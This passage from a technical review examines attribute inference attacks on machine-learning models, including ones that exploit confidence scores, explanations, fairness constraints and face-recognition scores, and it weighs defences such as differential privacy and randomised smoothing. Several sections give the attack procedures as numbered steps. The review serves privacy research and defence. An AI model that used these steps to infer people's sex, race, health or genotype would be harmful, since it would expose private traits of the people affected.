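| Texas, by discharge status | 17.3 → 7.3 | 20.5 → 4.3 | 75.1 → 75.2 |

The defence lowered model accuracy by at most 0.3 points, even though the model for the two sexes was trained on only two-thirds of the original records. In the easiest state to attack, the confidence-score attack's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 62.9%. According to the abstract, the defence "prevents any risk of targeted attacks", but gaps of 4 to 11 points remained between states or patient groups, so an attacker could still target the more vulnerable ones. The researchers didn't test the defence on the 1994 census, where the groups differ naturally.

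For comparison, training a model under a fairness constraint that equalises its error rates for men and women shrank the confidence-score gap only from 12.5 to 11.5 points and lowered the model's accuracy for women by 8 points. Because the model's accuracy was unrelated to the attacks' success across the 51 states, equalising the model's error rates does little to make the attacks equally successful against each group.

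As with the Texas patients, leaving people's records out may not protect them, because the 60 married high earners removed from group A still fit the income rule.

### A smaller gap can come with a higher average risk

Suppose a change in training lowers the attack's accuracy on group A from 80% to 70% and raises it on group B from 50% to 60%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. But because group A has 200 people and group B has 1,000, overall accuracy rises from 55% to 62%, and the attacker is right about 80 more people.

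When Dibbo and colleagues applied regularisation, the attack's accuracy on marital status fell from 85.9% to 78.4% for women and from 62.4% to 40.7% for men, which widened the gap between them from 23.5 to 37.7 percentage points. An attacker who noticed that most guesses about men were wrong could reverse them and be right 59.3% of the time. With a training set of 500 women and 10,000 men, a fairness constraint that equalises the share of each sex predicted to earn a high income raised the attack's accuracy on women from about 85% to 94%.

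Balancing the training data lowers every group's correlation to that of the weakest group, which may still be strong. If the weakest correlation were 0.5, the defence could close the gap between groups completely and the income rule would still be right for 75% of the remaining people in every group. The paper reports the gaps and the accuracy for the group that is easiest to attack, but not the average accuracy across everyone after the defence.

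Kabir and colleagues later designed a defence to reduce the average risk. It trains several models on subsets that contain equal numbers of vulnerable and other records, and combines their predictions by majority vote. On the 1994 census data, it lowered the confidence-score attack's accuracy from 70% to 63%, below the 66% that imputation achieved, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 79.1%.

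## Attributes revealed by predictions and explanations when they are not inputs

If a lender leaves sex out of its credit model, an attacker can't try "man" and "woman" and compare the results, because the model has no field for either value. The model can still reveal a customer's sex. Income, occupation and working hours differ on average between men and women, so predictions based on them usually differ too. Researchers call such attributes proxies. To exploit them, the attacker needs auxiliary data on people whose sex is known:

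1. Query the model about each person in the auxiliary data and note the output.
2. Train an attack model to predict the sensitive attribute from the output alone.
3. Get the target's output and feed it to the attack model.

An attacker can get the target's output with an ordinary query, unlike in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attack. However, an attacker who can write that query already knows the target's other attributes and, with enough auxiliary data, could infer the sensitive one at least as well by imputation. The output is more useful to someone who knows nothing about the customer except a credit score in a leaked file.

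### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a model scores each customer from 0 to 1 for the chance of having a high income. The shares below are invented.

| Score | Women (%) | Men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.8 or more | 3 | 15 |

An attacker who guesses "man" for every score of 0.4 or more correctly classifies 60% of the men and 75% of the women. The balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 67.5%. Always guessing the same sex gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the proportion of men and women. Moving the threshold to 0.2 or 0.6 lowers the attacker's balanced accuracy to 62.5%.

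Lopsided base rates can hide this leak. If the lender has 800 male and 200 female customers, even the lowest band contains more men (160) than women (90). An attack model that picks the more likely sex therefore predicts "man" for everyone. With the threshold at 0.4, the attacker flags 470 people as women and is right about 150 of them. This precision of 32% is higher than the base rate of 20%, but most of the guesses are still wrong.

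For this reason, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) adjust the attack model's threshold in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*. They choose the threshold that minimises (1 − TPR)² + FPR² on the auxiliary data. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of positive people the attack correctly identifies, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of negative people it flags by mistake. They remove race and sex from four datasets and train a neural network on each. The networks predict income (1994 census), reoffending (COMPAS, records of defendants in Florida), heavy use of medical care (MEPS) and whether a person in a photograph is over 35 (LFW). The table gives the attack's balanced accuracy in percent.

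| Data | Race: usual threshold | Race: adjusted | Race: labels only | Sex: usual threshold | Sex: adjusted | Sex: labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 50 | 61 | 56 | 56 | 68 | 58 |
| COMPAS | 62 | 62 | 62 | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| MEPS | 52 | 60 | 53 | 55 | 62 | 55 |
| LFW | 50 | 61 | 61 | 77 | 79 | 78 |

On the three tabular datasets, the attack never exceeds 68%. It does better at inferring the sex of people in the photographs, but someone who has the photograph can usually see this without a model.

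### Attacks on explanations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. A feature-attribution explanation gives every input a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained attack models on these numbers. One of the four explanation methods they tested, integrated gradients, compares the record x with a baseline x′, in this case the average record:

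φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor is how far the record's value for attribute i lies from the average. The second is the average slope of the model's output with respect to that attribute, along a straight line from the baseline to the record. In a linear model, the slope is the attribute's weight. If each weekly working hour adds 0.01 to the score and the average is 40 hours, someone who works 50 hours gets an attribution of +0.10.

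The formula shows why explanations are dangerous when the sensitive attribute is an input. If women are coded as 0 and men as 1, and 68% of the people in the data are men, the first factor is 0.32 for every man and −0.68 for every woman. As long as the slope has the same sign for everyone, the sign of one number in the explanation reveals a person's sex.

Duddu and Boutet tested this case and the case in which the owner leaves the attribute out. In the first, the attacker sees the explanations of other people's records but neither sees nor chooses the inputs. In the second, the attacker can submit records. They used the census and COMPAS data, records of 30,000 credit card customers and a survey of 21,790 law students, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). For comparison, they took the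 results of a predictions-only attack from *Dikaios* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), which had the same set-up.

They conclude that explanations alone reveal more than predictions alone. The results mostly support this when the attribute is among the inputs. Explanations gave F1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00 for race in COMPAS, compared with 0.69 for predictions, and 0.91 to 0.96 for sex in the census data, compared with 0.79. But explanations did no better than predictions on the credit data.

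When the sensitive attribute was not an input, explanations did not consistently score higher than predictions. Across 32 comparisons (four explanation methods, four datasets and two attributes), explanations scored higher in 14, lower in 14 and the same in four.

The F1 scores also make the attacks look more successful than they are. An attacker who labels everyone positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, which gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). The table uses this formula with approximate base rates, which come mainly from Aalmoes and colleagues' slightly different versions of the same data.

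| Attribute left out | Base rate | F1: everyone positive | F1: predictions | F1: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: race | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Census: sex | 68% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| COMPAS: race | about 50% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63–0.65 |
| COMPAS: sex | 81% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |

Sex in the census data is the only case where an attack using explanations beats an attacker who never looks at the model. Even in that case, the comparison with predictions depends on the threshold. The reported precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of roughly 67% to 71% for explanations and 52% for predictions. But the predictions-only attack used a threshold that maximised F1, and it labelled more than 90% of people as men. Aalmoes and colleagues reached 68% on census data from predictions alone with a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, though they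 attacked a smaller network.

Duddu and Boutet argue that their attack exploits information the model has memorised, because the sensitive attributes barely correlate with the other attributes or the label. This argument is weak. They report a correlation of 0.01 between sex and income in the census data, but Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found 0.22 in the same data. A low average correlation across dozens of columns can also hide a single column that reveals the sensitive attribute. For example, the original census file has a relationship field whose values include "husband" and "wife".

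### What a fair comparison requires

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Duddu and Boutet's is the only one that sets out to infer a single hidden attribute. The reviewers recommend comparing each attack with the same attack minus the explanation:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

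Here M is the measure of success, A the attacker, o the prediction, e the explanation, K the attacker's other knowledge and Q the number of queries. For attribute inference, they also want comparisons with guessing from base rates and from the proxies themselves.

Duddu and Boutet came close to making the first comparison when they gave the attack model both predictions and explanations. The F1 score for sex in the census data was 0.63 to 0.70, below the 0.80 for predictions alone. An ideal attacker could ignore useless information, so the drop suggests a problem with the attack model or its threshold. Oksuz and colleagues nevertheless accept the finding that explanations outperform predictions, even for attributes the model never receives.

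The argument is stronger for leaked reports. A bank may explain a decision to a customer, who then shares the explanation or has it stolen. Whoever gets the report may not know the customer's details, so the attributions can reveal new information. The review describes attacks that reconstruct a person's inputs from such reports. For a linear regression with exact Shapley values (a widely used kind of attribution), the reconstruction is perfect. An attacker could then use the recovered proxies to infer an attribute that was never an input, even if the person's data was not used in training.

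That also helps explain why protecting the training data does little here. Allana and colleagues ran 352 attacks on protected systems, all with the sensitive attribute among the inputs. Training on synthetic records reduced the attack's success in 48% of cases and increased it in the rest. Differentially private training, with ε from about 0.01 to 5, reduced it in 44%. Adding noise to the finished explanations reduced it in 119 of 128 attacks (93%). In the best case, for sex in the census data, success fell by 49%, to about the level of a coin toss.

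Adding noise to the explanations doesn't change the predictions, so an attacker can still use the predictions. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that someone who can request the same explanation repeatedly may be able to combine the noisy copies. Allana and colleagues found that the noise mostly didn't change their measures of explanation quality. This is surprising for noise strong enough to hide an input, and may mean the measures aren't very sensitive.

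### Equal predictions across groups

An attack on outputs alone works only if outputs differ between groups. Some fairness rules forbid exactly that. Demographic parity requires a model to give a positive prediction equally often in each group:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 0] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1],

where Ŷ is the predicted label and S the sensitive attribute. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the highest balanced accuracy an attacker can reach from the label alone is

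½ (1 + |Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 0]|).

The proof is short because an attacker who sees one of two labels has only four possible rules for guessing S. Two always give the same answer, so their balanced accuracy is ½. The third guesses S = Ŷ. Its balanced accuracy is ½(Pr[Ŷ = 0 | S = 0] + Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1]), which equals ½(1 + Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 0]). The fourth guesses S = 1 − Ŷ, which reverses the sign of the difference. The attacker picks the rule with the highest balanced accuracy.

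If the lender in the invented example approves everyone with a score of at least 0.6, it approves 35% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 0.25, so an attacker who sees only the approval can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 62.5%. For an attacker who sees the scores, the gap is the largest difference between the groups' shares over any set of scores. The share of men exceeds the share of women by 10, 13 and 12 percentage points in the top three bands, so the gap is 0.35 and the limit is 67.5%. The threshold of 0.4 was therefore the best possible attack on those bands. The limit falls to 50% only if both groups have the same distribution of scores.

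A different rule, equalised odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, but it usually still leaves a leak. The gap in predictions equals (TPR − FPR) times the gap in true outcomes, where both rates now describe the lender's model. If 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and the model has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, the predictions differ by 0.12 and the attacker can reach 56%. The leak disappears only if the true outcomes are equally common in both groups or the model's TPR equals its FPR, which would make its predictions useless.

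Aalmoes and colleagues tested two training methods meant to equalise predictions across groups. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the main network's outputs, and penalises the main network when the second one succeeds. Exponentiated gradient descent combines several classifiers to satisfy demographic parity. Both methods brought the attack's accuracy to about 50% on all four datasets. They also worked when the model was trained on Alabama census data and the attacker's auxiliary data came from other states.

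Exponentiated gradient descent lowered the model's accuracy by 5% on MEPS and 15% on the census data. About 76% of people in the census data earn less than $50,000, and ordinary networks predict income correctly for 82% to 85%. If this network started in that range, it ended up less accurate than a model that always predicts "under $50,000", which would satisfy demographic parity perfectly and reveal nothing about sensitive attributes.

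The proof covers only models whose outputs are in fact equally distributed, so the training method also has to achieve the equality it aims for. In *Dikaios*, earlier the same year, Aalmoes and colleagues had studied the same two methods on five datasets and called their effect on attribute leakage unpredictable, because it varied with the size of each group. An owner should therefore measure the gap in the finished model rather than assume the method has closed it.

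### When knowing that a model is fair helps the attacker

The bound limits an attacker who has only the output. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who knows the prediction, the true label and every attribute except the sensitive one for everyone in the training set. The attacker also knows that the model satisfies a fairness rule on that data, and tries to reconstruct the sensitive values.

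Suppose the model approves 30% of men and 30% of women. The attacker first guesses each person's sex by imputation, and finds approval rates of 38% among the guessed men and 14% among the guessed women. Because these rates differ, some of the guesses must be wrong, so the attacker relabels people, starting with the least certain guesses, until the rates match. Formally, the attacker chooses new values s*ᵢ that minimise the total confidence pᵢ of the changed guesses, subject to the fairness rule.

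Most of the corrections were right. With demographic parity, accuracy rose from 81% to 86% for sex in the census data, from 72% to 76% for race in a larger dataset of Texas incomes, and from 86% to 88% for age group in Texas insurance data. Part of the gain may come from undoing a bias in the first guesses, since the researchers trained the attack model to weight both groups equally, regardless of their base rates.

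Keeping the fairness rule secret is a weak defence, because the attacker can estimate it. Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy wouldn't stop the correction either, because the correction relies on group statistics. Fairness training can therefore stop a prediction alone from revealing someone's sex but still help an attacker who has the rest of the training data.

### Traits of the people a classifier recognises

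A face-recognition model has no field for hair colour, and each of its classes is one person. The attacker in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* has no photograph of the target and knows only which class to ask about. The attack uses photographs of strangers:

1. Edit each photograph with an image generator to make versions that differ in one trait, such as black, blond, brown and grey hair.
2. Discard the sets in which a separate classifier doesn't recognise the intended traits.
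3. Submit the remaining images and read the model's raw score, or logit, for the target's class.
4. In each set, credit the winning trait with its lead over the runner-up.
5. Add up the leads over about 100 sets and choose the trait with the highest total.

Against one widely used type of network, the attack correctly inferred gender and glasses for about 94% of people, racial appearance for 84% and hair colour for 82%. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two and 25% on the others. Imputation can't explain these results, since the attacker starts with no details of the target. But if the classes carry people's names, an attacker could often guess gender from the name alone.

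The researchers chose people whose photographs consistently showed the same trait, so the attack would probably do worse on someone who dyes their hair. They also found that training a model to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to fool it) increased the leak. On one set of cropped faces, the attack's accuracy on gender rose from 93.1% to 96.6%, although the model's accuracy at recognising people fell by about five percentage points. They attribute the increased leak to such training making a model rely more on features people can see, such as eyes and hair.

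## Countermeasures for a model behind an interface

The owner of a model can change what the interface returns, how the model learns, or how the service handles each query. How well these defences work depends on what the model reveals. Some protect information about the training records well but do almost nothing to hide patterns that hold across the population.

### Returning less information

The simplest change is to report confidence scores less precisely. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this in 2015, but only against their face-reconstruction attack. When limited to queries, that attack finds each adjustment to the image by changing every pixel slightly and measuring how the score changes, which takes roughly 20,000 queries. Rounding the scores hides these small changes. When they rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, the face was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced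 no image. They did not test an attacker who adapts, for example by making larger changes to the image.

The result is weak evidence about attribute inference, where the attacker replaces one value with another and the score may move much further. In the earlier Texas example, a patient's true procedure had a confidence of 0.62 with "Hispanic" and 0.58 without it. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both into 0.60, so the attacker can't tell them apart, but scores of 0.70 and 0.55 would still differ. Rounding would probably do more damage to the angular difference that attackers use to find vulnerable groups, because most of those scores lie between 0.95 and 1.

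Other defences add noise to the scores. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (Goldsteen, Ezov and Farkash, 2020) describes one of these, MLPrivacyGuard (2019), as effective against attackers who search for higher confidence in small steps. Attackers who compare two complete records don't search this way. Allana and colleagues found few defences for services that also return explanations. One method alters the decision rules to cap how confidently anyone can infer a sensitive attribute from a published report about the model.

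An owner can also withhold the scores and return only labels. This stops the confidence-score attack, the attacks that compare the model's confidence in the true label, and the calculation of angular differences. It doesn't stop the original black-box attack on decision trees, which needs only predicted labels, base rates and a table of the model's errors. It also doesn't stop attacks that train an attack model on labels, one of which did as well on the census data as the attack with scores. These attackers look for cases where changing the sensitive value changes the label, and a service can't hide the label and still be useful. Withholding the scores also prevents honest customers from learning how sure the model is.

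With randomised response, the service returns the predicted label with a fixed probability and otherwise picks another label at random. *Robust Privacy* tests this against a label-only attack that reconstructs faces. When the service returned its real prediction 95% of the time, the attack succeeded for 71% of the targets, compared with 73% against the undefended model. An attacker can also repeat a query and take the most common answer, unless the service always gives the same reply to the same input.

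### Making the model rely less on the attribute

Queries reveal nothing about an attribute that never affects the output, so an owner may try to reduce its effect during training. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues did this by controlling where a decision tree tests the sensitive attribute. Their training procedure considers the attribute only after selecting ℓ − 1 others, where ℓ is an adjustable setting, and then removes it from consideration. For each ℓ from 1 to 12, they trained trees on 100 random samples of the steak survey, each containing 90% of the data, and ran their white-box attack to infer who had cheated on a partner.

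The attack did worst when the attribute was near the top or the bottom of the tree. With the attribute at the top, the trees predicted steak preferences best, and the attack was only about 1% more accurate than answering "no" for everyone. The trees tested the attribute most often when it was placed at level ℓ = 8, about six times as often as at ℓ = 12. At ℓ = 12, many branches end before reaching the attribute, so the attacker can only guess the more common answer for those branches.

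This was a small test. The trees predicted steak preferences correctly only 30% to 40% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the countermeasure would harm a useful model. One per cent of the 332 respondents is about three people, and the white-box attack on the original tree had flagged nobody wrongly. An attack with accuracy close to the baseline could therefore still correctly expose a few people.

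Goldsteen and colleagues developed the idea into what they call privacy-guided training. The owner marks some attributes as sensitive, and the procedure limits their use in one of three ways:

- It penalises them. A tree normally chooses the test that leaves the lowest entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. The procedure multiplies the entropy of a test on a sensitive attribute by 1 + w, where w is between 0 and 1. If a test on the sensitive attribute leaves an entropy of 0.50 and the next best test leaves 0.60, a weight of 0.3 raises the first figure to 0.65, and the tree chooses the other test.
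- It bans them from the upper levels of the tree, where each test affects more people.
- It caps the number of tests on them. The tree grows one level at a time, so that one side can't use up the whole allowance.

The aim is to lower the attribute's importance, which is

Imp = Σ (nᵢ / N) · [Sᵢ − (n_left / nᵢ) · S_left − (n_right / nᵢ) · S_right].

The sum covers every point i where the tree tests the attribute. nᵢ is the number of training records that reach point i, N is the size of the training set and Sᵢ is the entropy at point i. The subscripts "left" and "right" refer to the two groups the test creates. An attribute is important if its tests sort many records well.

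The second method rules out the placement that worked best in 2015. A single test at the top counts as one use of the attribute, but it affects every record, so it can have high importance. The two studies used different data and attacks, and neither shows which placement is safer in general.

Goldsteen and colleagues tested decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost (which combines many small trees) on 24,455 records from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 12,958 applications to nursery schools in Slovenia. The cap on the number of tests was the only method that succeeded for at least one attribute with every type of model on both datasets. In one experiment, weights lowered the combined importance of six randomly chosen attributes from 0.507 to 0.243, while the tree stayed about 92% accurate. However, the paper's summary of results doesn't list weights as a success for decision trees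 on that dataset. The researchers couldn't lower the importance of some attributes without considerably harming the model.

They then attacked one attribute in each dataset: whether a GSS respondent was very happy, and whether a nursery applicant's social circumstances were problematic. The black-box attacker trained a neural network on complete records and the tree's predictions. The white-box attacker also used the number of training records on each path. Both attacks became less accurate as the attribute's importance fell.

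Two further experiments support the explanation and show that poorer predictions alone don't account for the protection. When the researchers restricted other attributes instead, the model became less accurate but the attacks worked as well as before. When they raised the importance of happiness, the attacks improved although the model's accuracy hardly changed.

Lowering an attribute's importance in the tree does not prevent imputation. A network trained on the same complete records, but without access to the tree, did equally well whatever the tree's importance values were. The countermeasure can therefore remove only what the model adds to the attacker's guess.

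Goldsteen and colleagues also point out that an owner can sometimes delete the attribute. They could drop the GSS question about X-rated films, which many earlier attacks targeted, without harming the model's accuracy. Proxies for the attribute remain after deletion, but an owner can try to reduce their effect on the output with fairness training.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits the effect of each training record on the model, rather than the effect of each attribute. At every training step, DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, scales down any record's gradient that exceeds a set size, adds up the gradients, and adds random noise to the total. A single record can then move the parameters only slightly, and the noise obscures that movement.

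Yeom and colleagues proved that pure ε-differential privacy limits an attacker's advantage at membership inference to e^ε − 1. The same limit applies to attribute inference, because any advantage at inferring attributes carries over to detecting members. At ε = 0.1, an attribute inference attack's accuracy on training records can therefore exceed its accuracy on the general population by at most about 0.11.

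A later result limits the attacker's success directly. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows every training record except the target's, and also knows how likely each possible version of the target record is. Let b be the chance that this attacker's best guess is right without the model. Let f(α) be the lowest false negative rate that any membership test can achieve when its false positive rate is α. They prove that

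Pr[correct guess with the model] ≤ 1 − f(b).

For pure ε-differential privacy, the right-hand side is the smaller of e^ε · b and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − b). The table gives its value for the two warfarin genes and for an attribute with 100 equally likely values.

| Best guess without the model | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 equally likely values) | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.3% |
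| 36% (VKORC1) | 39.8% | 76.5% | 99.6% |
| 75% (CYP2C9) | 77.4% | 90.8% | 99.8% |

These limits use ε alone. Using the actual curve f for a given training method often gives a tighter limit. For the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6, a standard analysis puts the limit on an attacker's gain over the best guess at more than 99 percentage points. An older numerical method puts it at 73 points, and the method of Kulynych and colleagues puts it at 52. Their method also lets an owner add about 20% less noise for the same calculated risk. In one text-classification task, this raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

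They add that for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the possible gain from the census data is below 0.001 percentage points. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because under their definition the best guess for everyone is "healthy", which is right 99.99% of the time. Even with no privacy protection, no attack could improve on that by more than 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy again doesn't show whether an attacker can find the few people who are ill.

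The baseline also restricts what the theorem covers, because the attacker in the proof already knows the true population rates, like the perfect guesser in Yeom and colleagues' alternative measure. A real attacker may know much less and learn those rates from the model, and the theorem does not limit how much this improves the attacker's guesses.

### Protecting only the sensitive attribute

Ordinary differential privacy hides a whole record, even if most of it is public. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker guarantee called feature differential privacy. In its simplest form, it compares two datasets that differ only in the private attributes of one record. If genotype is private and age is public, changing one patient's genotype must barely change the distribution of trained models, but the model may reveal that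 patient's age.

One training method splits the loss into two parts. The first depends only on the public attributes, so its gradient needs no noise. The second is the difference between the full loss and the first part, and the method clips and adds noise only to the gradient of this second part. The better the first part approximates the full loss, the less noise the training needs.

Private training gets some of its protection from using a random batch of records at each step, since an attacker doesn't know whose records are in the batch. An exact public gradient from the same batch could reveal this, so the method draws separate batches for the private and public parts.

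The researchers prove the same kind of limit as Kulynych and colleagues, except that the baseline attacker also knows the target's public attributes. For a given ε, the protection against inferring the private attributes matches that of ordinary differential privacy, but model quality can suffer much less. When they trained an image generator on animal faces at ε = 8, treating a blurred version of each picture as public reduced the generated images' distance from real ones, on a standard measure, from 286.7 to 101.9. Performance improved less on an advertising dataset than on a shopping dataset, because the advertising dataset's public attributes contained little useful information on their own.

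However, feature differential privacy doesn't necessarily prevent membership inference. It may be easy to tell that someone with a rare combination of public attributes was in the training set.

### The warfarin trial

In a medical model, the noise can harm patients' health. In a 2014 study, Fredrikson and colleagues built differentially private versions of the warfarin formula, attacked them, and simulated what would happen if doctors used them. They tested ε at 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100, with 100 private models at each value.

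They compared two methods, one that adds noise to the function the regression minimises and one that publishes a noisy version of the patient data, from which anyone can fit a regression.

The first method eliminated the gap between training and validation patients on VKORC1 at ε of 1 or less. At ε = 1, the attack was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, far below the theoretical limit of 76.5% in the table above. The gap returned at ε = 5 and above, and at ε = 20 the attack did nearly as well as against the ordinary formula.

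The noisy datasets leaked more. At every ε, training patients were easier to attack than validation patients, with a gap of 3.9 to 5.9 points in the area under the ROC curve, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary formula without privacy protection. Exposure can therefore differ at the same ε, and publishing a noisy dataset can reveal more than publishing a model.

The simulated trial drew patients from the 853 in the validation group and followed each for 90 days:

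1. Each patient received an initial dose in three parallel versions of the trial. One used the standard 10 mg a day, one used the ordinary genetic formula and one used a private formula.
2. A model of how the body processes warfarin predicted how quickly the patient's blood would clot.
3. At simulated clinic visits, published medical rules adjusted the dose.
4. The researchers converted the clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, using rates from earlier medical studies.

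For ε of 5 or less, the private formulas raised the risk of bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard dose. The increases were statistically significant, except for bleeding with the noisy datasets at ε above 1. At ε of 20 or more, there was evidence that the private formulas could be safer than the standard dose, but they gave little privacy. Every tested formula private enough to stop the attack was less safe than the standard dose, which uses no genetic data and so reveals none.

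The outcome depends on the methods available in 2014 and on the size of the dataset. Differential privacy has to obscure any one record, however large the dataset is. With 2,644 patients, the noise needed to do that also damaged the general relationship between gene and dose, which weakened the attack on everyone. With far more patients, the same ε could leave that relationship almost intact, making the formula more useful to both doctors and attackers.

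### Why private training didn't stop the white-box attack

Jayaraman and Evans trained differentially private versions of their two networks, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The census network remained 86% accurate, but the Texas network's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% without privacy to 30%. Neither private network was more accurate on its training records than on others, so the training had removed the overfitting that the simplest membership test relies on.

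The white-box attack, which looks for neurons that correlate with the sensitive value, still worked. The table shows what share of the 100 records ranked most likely to have the sensitive value actually had it, for attackers with 5,000, 500 or 50 auxiliary records. The middle row shows the other defence the researchers tried, removing the most exposed people and retraining the model.

| Training | Texas: 5,000 | Texas: 500 | Texas: 50 | Census: 5,000 | Census: 500 | Census: 50 |
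|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Exposed records removed | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Differentially private | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Most of the differences are within the margin of error, and none shows a clear benefit. On the census data, private training may have helped the attacker, since the average correlation between the ten best neurons and being Asian rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

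The Texas results separate the two kinds of leakage. Against the private network, the attack was correct for 49% of the patients it flagged from the training set and 48% of those it flagged from outside the set. The advantage is therefore 0.01, which means differential privacy limited the leakage specific to training records, as intended. But an attacker with 50 records was correct for 46% of the flagged patients with the network and only 24% without it. This 22-point gain comes from what the network had learned about Hispanic patients in general.

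Keeping a model's parameters private blocks this attack, and the black-box attack in the same study did no better than chance on its own. Restricting access was therefore more effective here than either change to the training, but it can fail if someone steals the model or the owner later publishes it.

### Predictions that stay the same for similar people

Training a face recogniser to resist adversarial examples made it reveal more about people's traits. *Robust Privacy* uses a different robustness technique, certified robustness, which guarantees that a classifier returns the same label for every input within some distance of a given one. If a person would get the same label at age 45 as at 55, the label can't help an attacker choose between those ages.

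A record x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α,

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < R.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the service receives x or some x′ within the radius, and the attacker sees only the label. If both records get the same label, the attacker guesses which one was sent and is right half the time. The labels differ with probability at most α, so the attacker's chance of being right is at most ½(1 − α) + α = ½ + α/2. The experiments use α = 0.01, which gives a bound of 50.5%.

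The same guarantee covers a single attribute. Changing only the sensitive value t by less than R moves the whole record by less than R, so the label stays the same. An attacker who knows everything else about the person therefore can't use the label to rule out any value between t − R and t + R.

An owner can add this protection to a finished model by a method called randomised smoothing:

1. Make N copies of the submitted record and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each.
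2. Classify every copy and return the commonest label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit p_A on the probability of that label and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other.
4. Certify the radius R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. If the vote is too close, certify nothing.

With noise of 4 years on age and limits of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is about 9.3 years.

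The researchers tested this on 100,000 medical insurance records. The model predicts whether a customer is high-risk, and the attacker, who sees only the label, wants to know the customer's age. For a customer labelled high-risk, the attacker keeps the other attributes fixed and searches between 0 and 60 for the lowest age at which the label stays "high-risk". The customer's age could then be anywhere from that age to 60, and a longer interval means better privacy. Noise is measured in standard deviations of the inputs.

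| Noise σ | Noisy copies per query | Median interval (years) | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 23.42 | 99.9 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 26.70 | 91.2 |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 27.73 | 92.9 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 28.37 | 82.0 |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 29.96 | 84.2 |

The strongest setting widened the interval by about six and a half years and reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points. A model that labeled no customers high-risk would be correct for 63% of them. Using more noisy copies improved both privacy and accuracy, but each query then requires 5,000 runs of the model.

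A certificate does not necessarily mean that the defense improved privacy. At σ = 0.1, the median certified radius was 4.97 years, which guarantees an interval of about 10 years, but the undefended model already left the attacker with an interval of more than 23 years. At σ = 1.0, the radius reached 14.06 years and the attacker's interval grew. The researchers argue that the measured growth understates the benefit because the search ignores ages above 60.

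The experiment covers one continuous attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, the guarantee helps only if the radius reaches the other value. Both queries then return the same label, so the attacker learns nothing by comparing them, but the model can't use the attribute to distinguish that person's two possible records. The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from guessing based on other knowledge. One who knows that most people with a given medical record are about 55 can still guess 55.

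Against the label-only face reconstruction, smoothing with σ = 0.05 cut the attack's success from 73% to 21% while the model stayed 98.4% accurate. Training with DP-SGD cut it to 17%, but only when the model's accuracy fell to 61.7%. This isn't a fair test of differential privacy's formal guarantee, because ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, which is too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. Smoothing also didn't reliably stop someone from training a copy of the model on its answers, and such a copy can preserve the broad patterns in the data.

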